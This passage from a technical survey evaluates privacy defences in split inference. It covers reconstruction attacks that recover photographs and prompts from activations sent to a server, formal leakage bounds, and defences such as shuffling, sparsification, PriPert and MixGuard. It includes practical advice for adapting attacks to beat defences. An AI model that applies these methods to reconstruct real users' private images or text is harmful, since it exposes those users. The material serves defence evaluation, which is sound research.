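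The attacker needs only query access to the real client model, but must also have images similar to the model's training images. Yang and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 that classified gender in CelebA. The table gives SSIM for an ordinary inverse network, then with distillation.

| Split point | No defence | Adversarial learning | Laplace noise | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second block | 0.785 | 0.370 → 0.618 | 0.289 → 0.500 | 0.416 → 0.591 |
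| Third block | 0.698 | 0.331 → 0.452 | 0.332 → 0.415 | 0.370 → 0.460 |
| Fourth block | 0.625 | 0.369 → 0.417 | 0.364 → 0.398 | 0.375 → 0.402 |
| Average pooling | 0.551 | 0.405 → 0.420 | 0.372 → 0.387 | 0.371 → 0.396 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.452 | 0.399 → 0.397 | 0.376 → 0.386 | 0.382 → 0.389 |

At the second block, distillation lowered the attack's mean squared reconstruction error against the adversarial learning defence by 74.2 per cent, from 0.124 to 0.032. The distiller can't add information about the private photograph, so the ordinary inverse network must have missed detail present in the activation. The clean activations probably gave the attack a useful intermediate target. The distiller's extra layers may also account for part of the gain, and this comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the target.

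Strengthening the defence also appeared more effective under the ordinary attack than under the attack with distillation. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues doubled the weight of adversarial learning from 1 to 2, which reduced accuracy from 83.1 to 79.8 per cent at the first split point. SSIM fell from 0.945 to 0.457 under the ordinary attack, but only from 0.950 to 0.678 with distillation.

The attacker doesn't need to know the client model's architecture. At that split point, with a weight of 2, shadow models with three different architectures gave SSIMs between 0.671 and 0.682.

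At deep split points, distillation barely improved the attack. The SSIM scores of about 0.4 there don't mean that the attack recovered the person, because CelebA's faces are aligned and a generic face already resembles all of them. On MNIST, distillation weakened the attack on adversarial learning after the first fully connected layer, lowering SSIM from 0.369 to 0.303. An evaluator should therefore run the original attack as well and report whichever does better.

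Yang and colleagues suggest splitting the network after at least one fully connected layer. But their evidence comes from inverse networks without a strong image prior. Such a prior helps most at deep split points, so DRAG or a similar attack might recover more.

### Shuffled patches

A vision transformer adds information about each patch's position at the start, and its later layers can process the patches' vectors in any order. A device can therefore shuffle the vectors before sending them to the server without affecting classification. Lei and colleagues tested this defence on CLIP-ViT-B/16 after layer 12.

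Shuffling misleads a search because the attack compares the candidate's first vector with the first one received, and so on, even though the two may now come from different parts of the picture. But the vectors still contain traces of their original positions. Lei and colleagues trained a small two-layer classifier to predict these positions. It was right 21.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.5 per cent for random guessing among 196 positions. On average, its guess was 2.34 steps from the correct position. If Lei and colleagues counted steps across the 14 by 14 grid of patches, random guesses would be about 9.3 steps away on average.

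The attacker then has to give each vector a different position. Lei and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the highest combined probability. This only partly restored the attacks. rMLE and likelihood maximisation failed. Some reconstructions from GLASS and DRAG kept key features of the photographs but were worse than without shuffling. In another test, the device also dropped half of the vectors.

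The failure doesn't show that shuffling removed the missing detail. There are 196! possible orders, so a secret order can hide at most

log₂(196!) ≈ 1,215 bits

or about 152 bytes. That is tiny compared with the activation, although it matters a lot to an attack that compares patches in order.

The adapted attack also still has an inconsistent objective. If the classifier puts some vectors in the wrong places, the true photograph no longer matches perfectly. The attacker could instead look for the best order π separately for each candidate:

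d(x) = min over π of Σ [1 − cos(f_c(x)ᵢ, h_π(i))]

With this distance, the true photograph scores 0 again. The search would be slower and might get stuck more often, because the best order can change whenever the candidate does. An attacker could sensibly use the classifier's order for the early updates and then let the order change. Until someone tests an attack of this kind, the evidence for shuffling is that it has resisted one adapted attack. That is better evidence than resisting an unchanged attack, but it doesn't establish that shuffling works.

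Dropping vectors is different because it removes values. But it may protect less than the number of missing vectors suggests, because each vector in a transformer's later layers can contain information about other patches.

### Values and positions in sparse activations

Many systems send only the largest values of an activation, mainly to save bandwidth. The server receives these values and a mask of their positions. Unlike dropout's mask, this mask depends on the image, so an attacker can use it as evidence about the image.

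Hoefler and colleagues separated the two parts, as described earlier for faces. They also ran the test on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, keeping the largest 5 per cent of values. The table gives SSIM for a white-box search and for an inverse network trained on each kind of message.

| What the device sends | Search | Inverse network |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.436 | 0.559 |
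| The largest values in their true positions | 0.213 | 0.435 |
| Their positions only | 0.059 | 0.428 |
| Their values in random positions | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Random positions only | 0.036 | 0.142 |

The inverse network reconstructs images almost as well from the positions alone as from the positions and values together, but recovers almost nothing from the values alone. To check that this last result wasn't due to an unsuitable attack, Hoefler and colleagues also trained two networks designed for unordered values, each with at least nine times as many parameters. These did no better than always returning the average image.

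The mask reveals a lot for its size. Recording which 5 per cent of 8,192 positions are kept takes at most about 2,350 bits (293 bytes), compared with 12,288 bytes for the uncompressed image. When Hoefler and colleagues kept only 2 per cent of the values, reconstruction from the positions still gave an SSIM of 0.349.

The attacker needs to know both the channel and the location of each value. SSIM fell to 0.136 when Hoefler and colleagues shuffled the channels and to 0.132 when they shuffled the locations within each channel. Both scores are about the same as for a random mask.

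The search failed on the mask even though Hoefler and colleagues had adapted its objective. The mask provides no values to match, so the adapted objective rewarded large activations in the kept positions and penalised the largest activations elsewhere. An image that exaggerates this difference can score better than the true photograph, so the objective is inconsistent. On faces, the search even reconstructed better from a mask with its blocks shuffled (0.161) than from the correct mask (0.076), although shuffling can only make the mask less informative.

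This search reached 0.516 on full activations of faces, so it would have passed a simple check with the defence off, but that check used a different objective, which compares values. When an attack's objective changes, the evaluator also needs to check the new one, for example on masks from a very shallow layer or with far more positions kept.

The inverse network needed a fair amount of data. With 100 auxiliary images it scored 0.173, only slightly above the score for random positions, and with 100,000 it scored 0.414. A network trained on images of other classes of objects did equally well.

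Hiding the positions is difficult because the server needs them too. Random positions reduced accuracy from 52.2 to about 16 per cent. A fixed mask would reveal nothing about the image, but the values in it would then leak. Hoefler and colleagues tried one fixed mask, and the unmodified server classified only 11 per cent of images correctly with it.

DISCO's mask also depends on the image, but it keeps or removes whole channels. With 128 channels, it can carry at most 128 bits, far fewer than the mask in this study. That is probably too little to reconstruct a photograph, but it could help to identify someone, since picking out one person from a gallery of 211 takes fewer than 8 bits. Hoefler and colleagues did not test channel pruning, so how much DISCO's mask reveals by itself is unknown.

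## Limits on reconstruction that do not rest on one attack

Let E be the error of the best possible attack on a defence. Running an attack with error e shows only that E ≤ e. Further attacks can lower this upper bound, but no number of failed attacks can establish a lower bound on E. For example, DRAG at first failed against DISCO, then succeeded after one change to the attack.

A mathematical lower bound is a proof that E ≥ B for every attack in a stated class, including attacks nobody has invented yet. An evaluator who has both B and e knows that E lies between them. If the two are far apart, either the bound is loose or the attack is weak, and the evaluator can't tell which from the numbers alone.

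### The Fisher-information bound

*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that random noise makes similar images hard to tell apart. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of receiving a given activation changes when the image changes slightly.

Suppose the device adds independent Gaussian noise n, with standard deviation σ, to every value and sends h = f_c(x) + n. The attacker knows f_c and σ but not the noise itself. The bound follows in four steps:

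1. The log-probability of receiving h from image x is log p(h | x) = −‖h − f_c(x)‖² / 2σ² + constant.
2. Its gradient with respect to the image is Jᵀ(h − f_c(x)) / σ², which equals Jᵀn / σ². Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each activation value changes when each input value changes slightly.
3. The Fisher information is the average of this gradient times its own transpose. The average of nnᵀ is σ² times the identity matrix, so I(x) = JᵀJ / σ².
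4. Averaging the diagonal of I(x) over the d input values gives the diagonal Fisher information leakage, dFIL = Tr(JᵀJ) / (dσ²).

An attack is unbiased if its reconstructions, averaged over many draws of the noise, equal the true image. For such attacks, a classical result called the Cramér-Rao bound gives

E‖x̂ − x‖² / d ≥ Tr(I(x)⁻¹) / d ≥ 1/dFIL

The second inequality holds because an average of reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average. The gap between the two can be large. If the information is 1 for one pixel and 0.01 for another, the middle expression is 50.5 but 1/dFIL is only about 2.

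dFIL accounts for the size of the activations, which the noise scale alone does not. Multiplying the activations by ten also multiplies the Jacobian by ten, so the device would need ten times as much noise to keep the same dFIL.

### An attacker with a prior

In the simplest case, f_c(x) = x, so the device sends h, the image itself plus noise. With σ = 0.5, the information about each pixel is 1/0.25 = 4, so dFIL is 4 and the bound is 0.25. An attacker who returns h unchanged is unbiased and has an error of exactly 0.25.

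Now suppose the attacker also knows that the pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The image and the noise then have the same variance, so the best estimate is h/2. The error is (n − x)/2, and its mean square is (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125, half the supposed minimum.

The theorem is still correct, because it covers only unbiased attacks and this one is biased. For a given x, its average answer is x/2. Attacks that use an image prior are generally biased in the same way, so the bound 1/dFIL does not cover the attacks that matter most.

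Maeng and colleagues include them by using the van Trees inequality, which adds the information in the prior. If π is the probability density of the images, let P = E‖∇ log π(x)‖² / d. Then every attack, biased or not, satisfies

E‖x̂ − x‖² / d ≥ 1 / (E[dFIL] + P)

For the Gaussian prior, P = 1/0.5² = 4, so the bound is 1/(4 + 4) = 0.125. The attacker who halves h has exactly this error, so no other attack can do better. The table gives both bounds for the same images at other noise levels.

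| Noise σ | dFIL | Bound for unbiased attacks | Bound for all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.248 |

The prior hardly matters when the noise is weak. When the noise is strong, an attacker can ignore the activation and always guess 0, with an error of 0.25. A bound of 25 then applies only to attackers who don't use the prior.

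The limit that covers all attacks holds only on average over images, because for any particular photograph there is an attack that always returns that photograph. Some images can therefore leak more than the average. Maeng and colleagues found the highest dFIL in pictures with simple shapes and strong colour contrast, and suggest calculating dFIL for each image to detect these cases.

The density π must also be smooth and fall to zero at the edges of its range, and the developer must know P. Nobody knows the density of real photographs, so Maeng and colleagues estimated its gradient by score matching, a technique related to the training of diffusion models. The estimate was unstable at first because photographs occupy a very thin region of the space of possible images. They fixed this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the images.

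On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated bound then held against both an unbiased search and an inverse network. When the added noise was reduced to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, an attack beat the bound at around 1/dFIL = 0.001. The cases where the bound held also need careful interpretation, because it applies to the noisy image rather than the clean one. An attacker who recovered the clean photograph perfectly would still have an error of 0.25² = 0.0625 against the noisy version. The estimated bound can therefore guide expectations for real photographs, but it doesn't prove a minimum reconstruction error.

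### Why DISCO and NoPeek get no bound

DISCO and NoPeek add no random noise, so they always send the same activation for the same photograph. As the noise scale σ shrinks to zero, JᵀJ/σ² grows without limit and 1/dFIL falls to zero, regardless of how many channels DISCO prunes or how low NoPeek brings the distance correlation. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2022) state in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* that Fisher information can be calculated only if the device adds random noise. Deng and colleagues' paper on InfoDecom places NoPeek among the defences that optimise a heuristic objective and have no strict guarantee.

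The bound can be zero even when part of the image is safe. Suppose a device holds two pixels and sends only the first, without noise. The second pixel is safe, but the information about the first is infinite, so the average is infinite and the bound is zero. If the device adds noise of 0.5 to the pixel it sends, dFIL becomes (4 + 0)/2 = 2. With the Gaussian prior, the bound for all attacks is then 1/6, or 0.167, compared with 0.125 if the device had sent both pixels with the same noise. Pruning can therefore raise the bound, but only if the device adds noise to what it still sends.

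The theorem also excludes encoders whose output jumps, and DISCO's activation jumps whenever a channel's score crosses the hard threshold. The formula can fail for such encoders. For example, if a device rounds each input to the nearest whole number and adds a little noise, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded number the same, so J is zero almost everywhere. The formula then gives an infinite error, even though the attacker learns every input to within about a half. A developer could keep the smooth curve from DISCO's training instead of the hard mask. For ordinary networks, Maeng and colleagues replaced ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a smooth function and used average pooling instead of max pooling.

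NoPeek is easier to combine with noise. It may also reduce J by making activations more alike, so the same noise gives a lower dFIL. But if NoPeek merely shrinks all the activations, the noise will harm the server's accuracy as much as it hinders the attacker.

### What a low dFIL costs

Maeng and colleagues tested noise on a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92.70 per cent accuracy when undefended. They also tried an improved version, which trains the network with noise, compresses the activation into fewer channels and adds a penalty to make the activation large relative to the noise it needs. They split the network after the first layer, the fourth block or the sixth block.

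| Split point | 1/dFIL | Accuracy, noise alone (%) | Accuracy, improved version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10.70 | 74.44 |
| Early | 100 | 10.14 | 57.97 |
| Middle | 10 | 22.11 | 91.35 |
| Middle | 100 | 12.94 | 84.27 |
| Late | 10 | 78.48 | 92.35 |
| Late | 100 | 33.54 | 87.58 |

With noise alone, accuracy at the early split fell to chance. The improved version made the middle and late splits practical, though accuracy again fell more on a harder task. On CIFAR-100, it dropped from 72.13 to 59.51 per cent at the middle split with 1/dFIL = 10.

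The setting is better read as a relative control on the strength of the defence. A setting of 10 does not mean that every attacker has an error of at least 10, since always returning the average image would give a far smaller error. When an inverse network was used as the attack, the SSIM of its reconstructions fell as 1/dFIL rose. But the attack also did badly at late split points where dFIL was still high. Two systems with the same dFIL can therefore leak different amounts, and Maeng and colleagues advise caution in using dFIL to compare systems. A lower dFIL for noisy NoPeek than for noisy DISCO would not by itself show that NoPeek protects better.

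### Guarantees from local Lipschitz constants

Differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee for statistics about many people, is poorly suited to split inference. In its usual form, it would require any two photographs to produce almost the same distribution of activations, leaving the server little information to tell them apart. When Maeng and colleagues set differential privacy and dFIL to the same unbiased error bound of 0.01, the network's accuracy was 33 per cent with differential privacy and 87.52 per cent with dFIL.

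Abhishek Singh and Praneeth Vepakomma, who had worked on DISCO and NoPeek, helped develop a less demanding version. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023), in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*, require only similar images to be hard to tell apart. For every two images x and x′ within a distance R, and every set S of possible messages M, the device must satisfy

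P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

If δ is negligible, the message can change the attacker's odds between the two images by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound is about 2.7 for ε = 1, but about 148 for ε = 5 and 22,000 for ε = 10.

The amount of noise depends on the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the activation can change within a neighbourhood of the image. The device works through these steps:

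1. It converts the image to a shorter vector using a trained encoder, so that distance reflects similarity of content instead of matching pixels.
2. It proposes a limit Δ on the local Lipschitz constant. Singh and colleagues used the average over the training images plus three standard deviations.
3. It finds how large a neighbourhood of the image respects this limit. Since the answer depends on the private image, it adds noise to it before deciding whether the neighbourhood is large enough.
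4. If the test fails, it sends no activation. If it passes, it adds Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to the activation and sends the result.

The test and the noisy activation each use ε, so the whole procedure guarantees 2ε. The noise scale covers images at a distance of 1. For a larger R, the developer would have to multiply the noise scale by R, because the activations could differ by up to ΔR.

This guarantee holds for each image, not just on average, and for an attacker with any prior and full knowledge of the system. It limits what the attacker learns from the message but not the final error, so an attacker who could already guess the picture still can. It also does not prevent the attacker from learning which neighbourhood the picture belongs to, and which pictures count as neighbours depends on the encoder in step 1.

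The table compares a plain client model with one trained using adversarial learning, contrastive learning and noise together. The UTKFace task had two classes, with chance at about 50 per cent, and the other two datasets have ten classes each.

| Dataset | Client model | No formal guarantee (%) | ε = 1 (%) | ε = 5 (%) | ε = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | plain | 93.0 | 42.8 | 88.3 | 92.1 |
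| MNIST | combined training | 92.1 | 51.4 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | plain | 77.9 | 22.8 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | combined training | 70.6 | 37.1 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| UTKFace | plain | 72.4 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| UTKFace | combined training | 71.2 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Accuracy is good only where the guarantee is weak. At ε = 1, a guarantee strong enough to matter to a user, even the best model got half of the handwritten digits wrong. Training against a simulated attacker gives no formal guarantee by itself, but it lowered the local Lipschitz constant, so the device needed less noise for the same guarantee.

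On an ordinary processor, the calculation took 2 seconds for an MNIST image and 3.5 seconds for a face. The time rises exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and the method handles only ReLU networks, so it is far from covering an encoder such as CLIP. Singh and colleagues also attacked the protected activations at several values of ε and R, mainly to show what R means. With a large enough R, the neighbourhood included images so different that their labels might change.

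### Bounds from the remaining uncertainty

The bound by Xia and colleagues, on which their training method CEM rests, uses conditional entropy. H(x | h) is the uncertainty about the image that remains after the attacker has received the activation, and every attack satisfies

E‖x̂ − x‖² / d ≥ exp(2H(x | h)/d) / 2πe

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so high remaining entropy implies high remaining variance. No attack can have a mean squared error below that variance, whatever prior the attacker has. In the Gaussian example above, this bound is again exactly 0.125.

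Xia and colleagues calculate the uncertainty that remains about an image as H(x), the uncertainty beforehand, minus the information that the noisy activation carries. They bound that information using the clusters that CEM fits to the activations. On CIFAR-10, each cluster has only about 1,700 training images from which to estimate its spread in all its dimensions.

The first part, H(x), is a bigger problem because nobody can calculate it for photographs. Xia and colleagues replace it with a constant they chose, and an error of 0.5 per input value in that constant would multiply the bound by e, or about 2.7. The theorem covers every attack, but the number they calculate is therefore a relative score, not a guaranteed error.

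This score closely tracked the results of a measured attack. Xia and colleagues trained several VGG-11 models with noise variances from 0.01 to 0.3, and the error of an inverse network rose exponentially with the estimated entropy, as expected from the theorem. However, changing the noise directly affects both the error and the entropy estimate, so this is an easier test than comparing different kinds of defence.

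Without noise the bound is zero, as with dFIL. Their results on CIFAR-10 test images give an idea of what NoPeek loses when noise is added. All four models compress the activation to eight channels.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Inverse network's MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression only | 90.87 | 0.0041 | 0.863 |
| NoPeek | 89.52 | 0.0082 | 0.779 |
| NoPeek and noise | 87.19 | 0.0159 | 0.664 |
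| NoPeek, noise and CEM | 87.08 | 0.0174 | 0.643 |

Adding noise lowered accuracy by another 2.3 points and nearly doubled the attacker's error, but at an SSIM of 0.664, much of the picture is still visible.

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, combine the two approaches in a measure called FSInfo:

FSInfo = E[log det I(x)] / 2d − ½ log(2πe)

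FSInfo uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix where dFIL uses the trace, so it takes a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one. For the two pixels with information 1 and 0.01, its error bound is 10, closer to the true 50.5 than dFIL's 2. But the derivation assumes an unbiased attacker. In the Gaussian example FSInfo gives a bound of 0.25, and the attacker with a prior again achieves a lower error.

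The determinant can also be misleading. If an activation contains fewer numbers than the image, some changes to the image don't affect it. The determinant is then zero, so the formula gives an infinite error even if the rest of the image is clearly visible. Deng and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the matrix, mainly to save time, and this also avoids the problem. The diagonal can only overstate the information, so the approximation does not overstate the protection. They also shrink the images before the calculation.

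FSInfo tracked the error of an inverse network better than dFIL, distance correlation or estimated mutual information did. Its correlation with changes in that error was 0.99 on both VGG-5 and ResNet-18, but each figure comes from only four split points and one type of attack. NoPeek lowered FSInfo on all three networks tested. In the protected VGG-5, however, leakage rose again at the first fully connected layer, so a split there would leak more than a split one layer earlier.

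Calculating FSInfo does not reduce accuracy, because a developer can assume noise that the device never adds. The result is then useful for ranking split points, but it does not bound attacks against the real, noiseless activation. Enforcing a chosen level does require adding noise, which InfoDecom sets with a formula of this kind.

### Whether anyone could recognise the picture

Apart from the Lipschitz guarantee, all these bounds concern mean squared error, which is a poor measure of whether someone can be recognised. Adding 0.3 to every pixel value of a dark photograph of a person gives an error of 0.09, slightly more than the attacker's error against InfoDecom, but the person would still be easy to recognise.

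An average over pixels can also hide where the error lies. If a face fills a fifth of the picture, an attacker could recover it perfectly, get the background wrong by 0.0625 and still have an average error of 0.05. This risk is realistic because Maeng and colleagues found that identifying features, such as the outline of a frog or the tyre of a car, leaked more than other pixels.

They also attacked noisy images with a pre-trained diffusion model. At 1/dFIL = 49.5, it reconstructed a photograph of a white car against a red background as a different white car against a red background. The pixel error was high, but the attacker had learned what the picture showed. A lower bound on squared error rules out near-perfect copies, which may be enough to protect fine print or the details of a medical scan, but an attacker may still learn what or who is in the picture.

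One remedy is to bound the error in features that matter more than pixels. Maeng and colleagues note that the van Trees inequality extends to smooth functions of the image. Bourne and Allison (*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, 2026) prove a bound for any fixed representation and apply it to LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance. They divide the attacker's root-mean-square error by that of the best guess from the prior alone, so a ratio of 1 means the attacker learned nothing useful. In the Gaussian example, the ratio is √(0.125/0.25), or 0.71.

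Their results concern attacks on a trained model, where noise hides one record among thousands. An activation describes a single photograph and must contain enough information for the server to classify it, so a similar bound for split inference would probably be weaker. LPIPS is also an imperfect measure of recognisability, but the theorem allows any fixed encoder, so a developer could in principle use the features of a face-recognition network instead.

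For identification, a bound on the chance of naming the right person would be more direct. Fano's inequality, which Deng and colleagues use for a worst-case version of their bound, provides one. If an activation carries I bits about which of 211 equally likely people is in the picture, any attacker is wrong with probability at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ 211

For every attacker to be wrong at least half the time, the activation must carry no more than about 2.9 bits of information about identity. The general limit on what a noisy activation can carry is far too loose to establish this, because it is 2,304 bits for 4,608 values with noise as strong as the signal. A useful guarantee would have to bound the information about identity separately, and none of these methods does that.

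## Testing defences for language models

A reconstructed prompt can match the original word for word, whereas a reconstructed photograph is almost always approximate. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one. In a split model, the client performs these steps, runs the first layers and sends the server one activation vector per token.

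Because tokens are discrete, an attacker can't change a word slightly and see whether the activations move closer to the target. But discreteness also lets the attacker correct small errors by choosing the token with the nearest embedding. If the nearest other embedding is 1 unit away from the true one, an attacker whose estimate is off by 0.4 still picks the right token, so noise that would blur an image may leave text fully readable.

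None of the studies below tested DISCO or NoPeek, so how the two would rank on text is unknown.

### Scoring recovered text

Precision is the share of tokens in the reconstruction that are correct, and recall is the share of the original's tokens that the attacker recovered. If an evaluator counts tokens wherever they appear, word order doesn't affect either score. ROUGE-L takes order into account. It uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has ℓ tokens, the original has m and the reconstruction has n, the usual form of the score is

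ROUGE-L = 2ℓ / (m + n)

Suppose the original is "the dog bit the man" and the attacker returns "the man bit the dog". Both sentences contain the same words, so precision and recall are both 100 per cent. The longest sequence of words they share in order is "the bit the", which is three of the five words, so ROUGE-L is 0.6.

The strictest score counts only texts recovered without error. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) tried to reconstruct 32-token passages from GPT-2's activations after the sixth layer. With the activations alone, the attacker recovered 94.2 per cent of tokens but only 13.7 per cent of whole passages. When the attacker also saw the gradients that the server returns during training, it recovered 97.4 per cent of tokens and 37.8 per cent of whole passages.

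Counting only whole passages recovered exactly can also make a defence look much better than it is. Secret mixup blends each activation with one from an earlier batch. Under this defence, the attacker recovered at most 1.5 per cent of passages exactly, but 83 to 91 per cent of tokens. If errors were independent, an attacker who got 90 per cent of tokens right would recover only 0.9³², or 3.4 per cent, of 32-token passages exactly. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, report that in the same experiment the attacker recovered 48 to 66 per cent of names and about 94 to 97 per cent of numbers. For a medical or financial text, those shares matter more than the share of passages recovered exactly.

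Results for sentence embeddings are weak evidence about split models, and vice versa, because the two give an attacker different information. A search system may store one vector for a whole sentence, whereas a split GPT-2 sends 768 numbers for each token, or 24,576 for a 32-token passage. Vec2Text, an earlier attack on sentence embeddings, guesses a text, computes its embedding and corrects the guess repeatedly until the embedding matches the stored one. The attacker has only that one vector to match, while an attacker on a split model can check each token against that token's activation.

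### ActInv

ActInv, an attack that *What Does the Server See?* introduced in May 2026, assumes that the server has the parameters of the whole model, including the client's layers and the embedding table. The attack has two phases:

1. The server starts with a randomly chosen embedding at each position and runs them all through the client's layers. It then adjusts the embeddings by gradient descent to lower the cosine distance between their activations and those it received, and repeats this 2,000 times.
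2. It replaces each finished embedding with the closest one in the table, which gives a token.

The first phase avoids the problem of discrete tokens by searching among embeddings that don't correspond to any token. The table shows the results for general questions averaging 36 tokens, with the client running the first five blocks of the model.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
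| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.83 | 98.54 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.95 | 99.49 | 0.99 |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.69 | 92.25 | 0.90 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.25 | 99.14 | 0.99 |

On medical conversations, which were about three times as long, precision and recall for these models were within about a point of the figures above. Attacking Qwen3-8B took around seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that different prompts almost surely give a language model different activations, which makes exact recovery possible in principle. Their proof concerns sequences of real tokens, so it doesn't guarantee that a search among embeddings that don't correspond to tokens will end at the right prompt. The scores provide the evidence that it usually does.

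Splitting the model at a deeper layer offers limited protection. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) presents attacks that recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states, including those of deep layers, in white-box and black-box settings. Against a defence based on differential privacy, the attacks still recovered text similar in meaning to the prompt, even when the defence greatly reduced the quality of the model's output.

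The ActInv tests also included Gaussian noise. The table shows precision on the general questions, along with the average quality of the model's answers, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4.

| Noise level | Precision, Qwen3-0.6B (%) | Quality, Qwen3-0.6B | Precision, Falcon3-1B (%) | Quality, Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.39 | 3.07 | 95.76 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.53 | 2.64 | 95.57 | 1.98 |
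| 1 | 3.63 | 0.54 | 78.72 | 0.53 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, precision barely changed until the noise was strong enough to push embeddings past their neighbours. It then collapsed, but by that point the answers were useless. On Falcon3-1B, the strongest noise ruined the answers but left most of the prompt readable.

### PriPert and the missing adaptive test

PriPert, a defence from the same study, uses gradients to choose which activation values to set to zero, picking those whose removal should cause the largest error in the recovered embeddings. Ordinary sparsification removes the smallest values. With half the values removed on Qwen3-0.6B, ActInv's precision was 37.3 per cent against PriPert and 92.9 per cent against ordinary sparsification. The answers were also better with PriPert, at 2.92 compared with 2.36.

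PriPert did not face a separate adaptive attack. The reason given in *What Does the Server See?* is that cosine distance is insensitive to zeros, so ActInv already ignores the removed values. This is only half true. The similarity between a candidate's activation f and the received activation h is

Σ fᵢhᵢ / (‖f‖ ‖h‖)

The zeros in h drop out of the sum, but ‖f‖ still includes the candidate's values at the removed positions. As with DISCO, the true input therefore doesn't match perfectly. If the values follow a normal distribution, removing the smallest half puts the true input at a distance of about 0.04, compared with 0.29 for a random half. PriPert doesn't choose the smallest values to remove, so it may mislead the search much more than ordinary sparsification.

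Some of PriPert's advantage could therefore disappear if the attacker calculated ‖f‖ from only the surviving positions. This is a one-line change, and a similar change greatly improved DRAG's results against DISCO, even though DRAG also used cosine distance.

The study also presents a theorem that, for a large enough perturbation, the attacker can't recover the true token by choosing the nearest embedding. The proof shows only that the recovered embedding is off by more than half the distance to the nearest other token. An error of that size is necessary for a wrong choice but not sufficient, because the true token is still the closest if the error points away from the other tokens.

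### MixGuard and its adaptive attackers

*The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MixGuard, a defence for split learning that hides a text's activations by mixing them with those of other texts. The client keeps the first and last layers and the server trains the middle ones, so the server never receives the labels.

Suppose the client wants to hide the activation h, using the activation u of another text. It forms two mixtures:

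q₁ = 3h + 2u

q₂ = 2h + 2u

Subtracting q₂ = 2h + 2u from q₁ = 3h + 2u gives h. To stop the server from doing this, the client mixes the two messages again and sends q₁ + q₂ = 5h + 4u and q₁ + 2q₂ = 7h + 6u. The server runs its layers on each message separately, and the client reverses both rounds of mixing on the results. The recovered results are approximate because the server's layers are not linear, so a small calibration network on the client corrects them.

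By default, MixGuard combines three texts into three messages and draws new secret weights for every batch. In most tasks the client also inserts random secret tokens into the text, and it adds noise to the gradients it returns. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached 45.5 per cent accuracy with MixGuard and 46.9 per cent without splitting. In a test on another dataset, the client and server exchanged 40 megabytes per example instead of 8.

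SIP is a fixed attack that trains an inverse network on other text. MixGuard lowered the attack's ROUGE-L on GSM8K from 0.760 to 0.042. Chen and colleagues then tested two attackers who knew how MixGuard works but not its secret weights or tokens.

The online attacker exploits how the calibration network is trained. To train this network, the client sends public text twice, once mixed and once plain, which gives the server exact pairs of messages and activations. The attacker trains an inverse model on these pairs and later applies it to private text. The offline attacker trains on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for twice as many passes through the data. However, it has to simulate the secret weights.

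Each attacker tried two strategies. In the joint strategy, the inverse model receives all the messages together. In the cancel strategy, the attacker first adds up the messages, hoping the other texts will cancel out. The table gives ROUGE-L on GSM8K and on CoLA, a set of short sentences that the model classifies as grammatical or not.

| Attacker | Strategy | CoLA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | joint | 0.094 | 0.147 |
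| Online | cancel | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Offline, with its own secret tokens | joint | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Offline, with its own secret tokens | cancel | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| Offline, without secret tokens | joint | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| Offline, without secret tokens | cancel | 0.261 | 0.292 |

The offline attacker did worse than the online one only when it inserted random tokens into its own training text. Chen and colleagues explain that these tokens differed from the client's, so the inverse model learned to handle the wrong disturbance. The mismatch was complete on CoLA, where MixGuard inserts no secret tokens because random words could make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical and its label wrong.

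Without those tokens, the offline attacker had the best scores in the table. Its 0.292 on GSM8K is about seven times SIP's score on Qwen3-1.7B. The scores below 0.05 are therefore evidence of a badly prepared attack, and an evaluator who had tried only that version would have greatly overestimated MixGuard. MixGuard still withstood these particular attackers fairly well, since 0.292 is far below the 0.760 reached without a defence.

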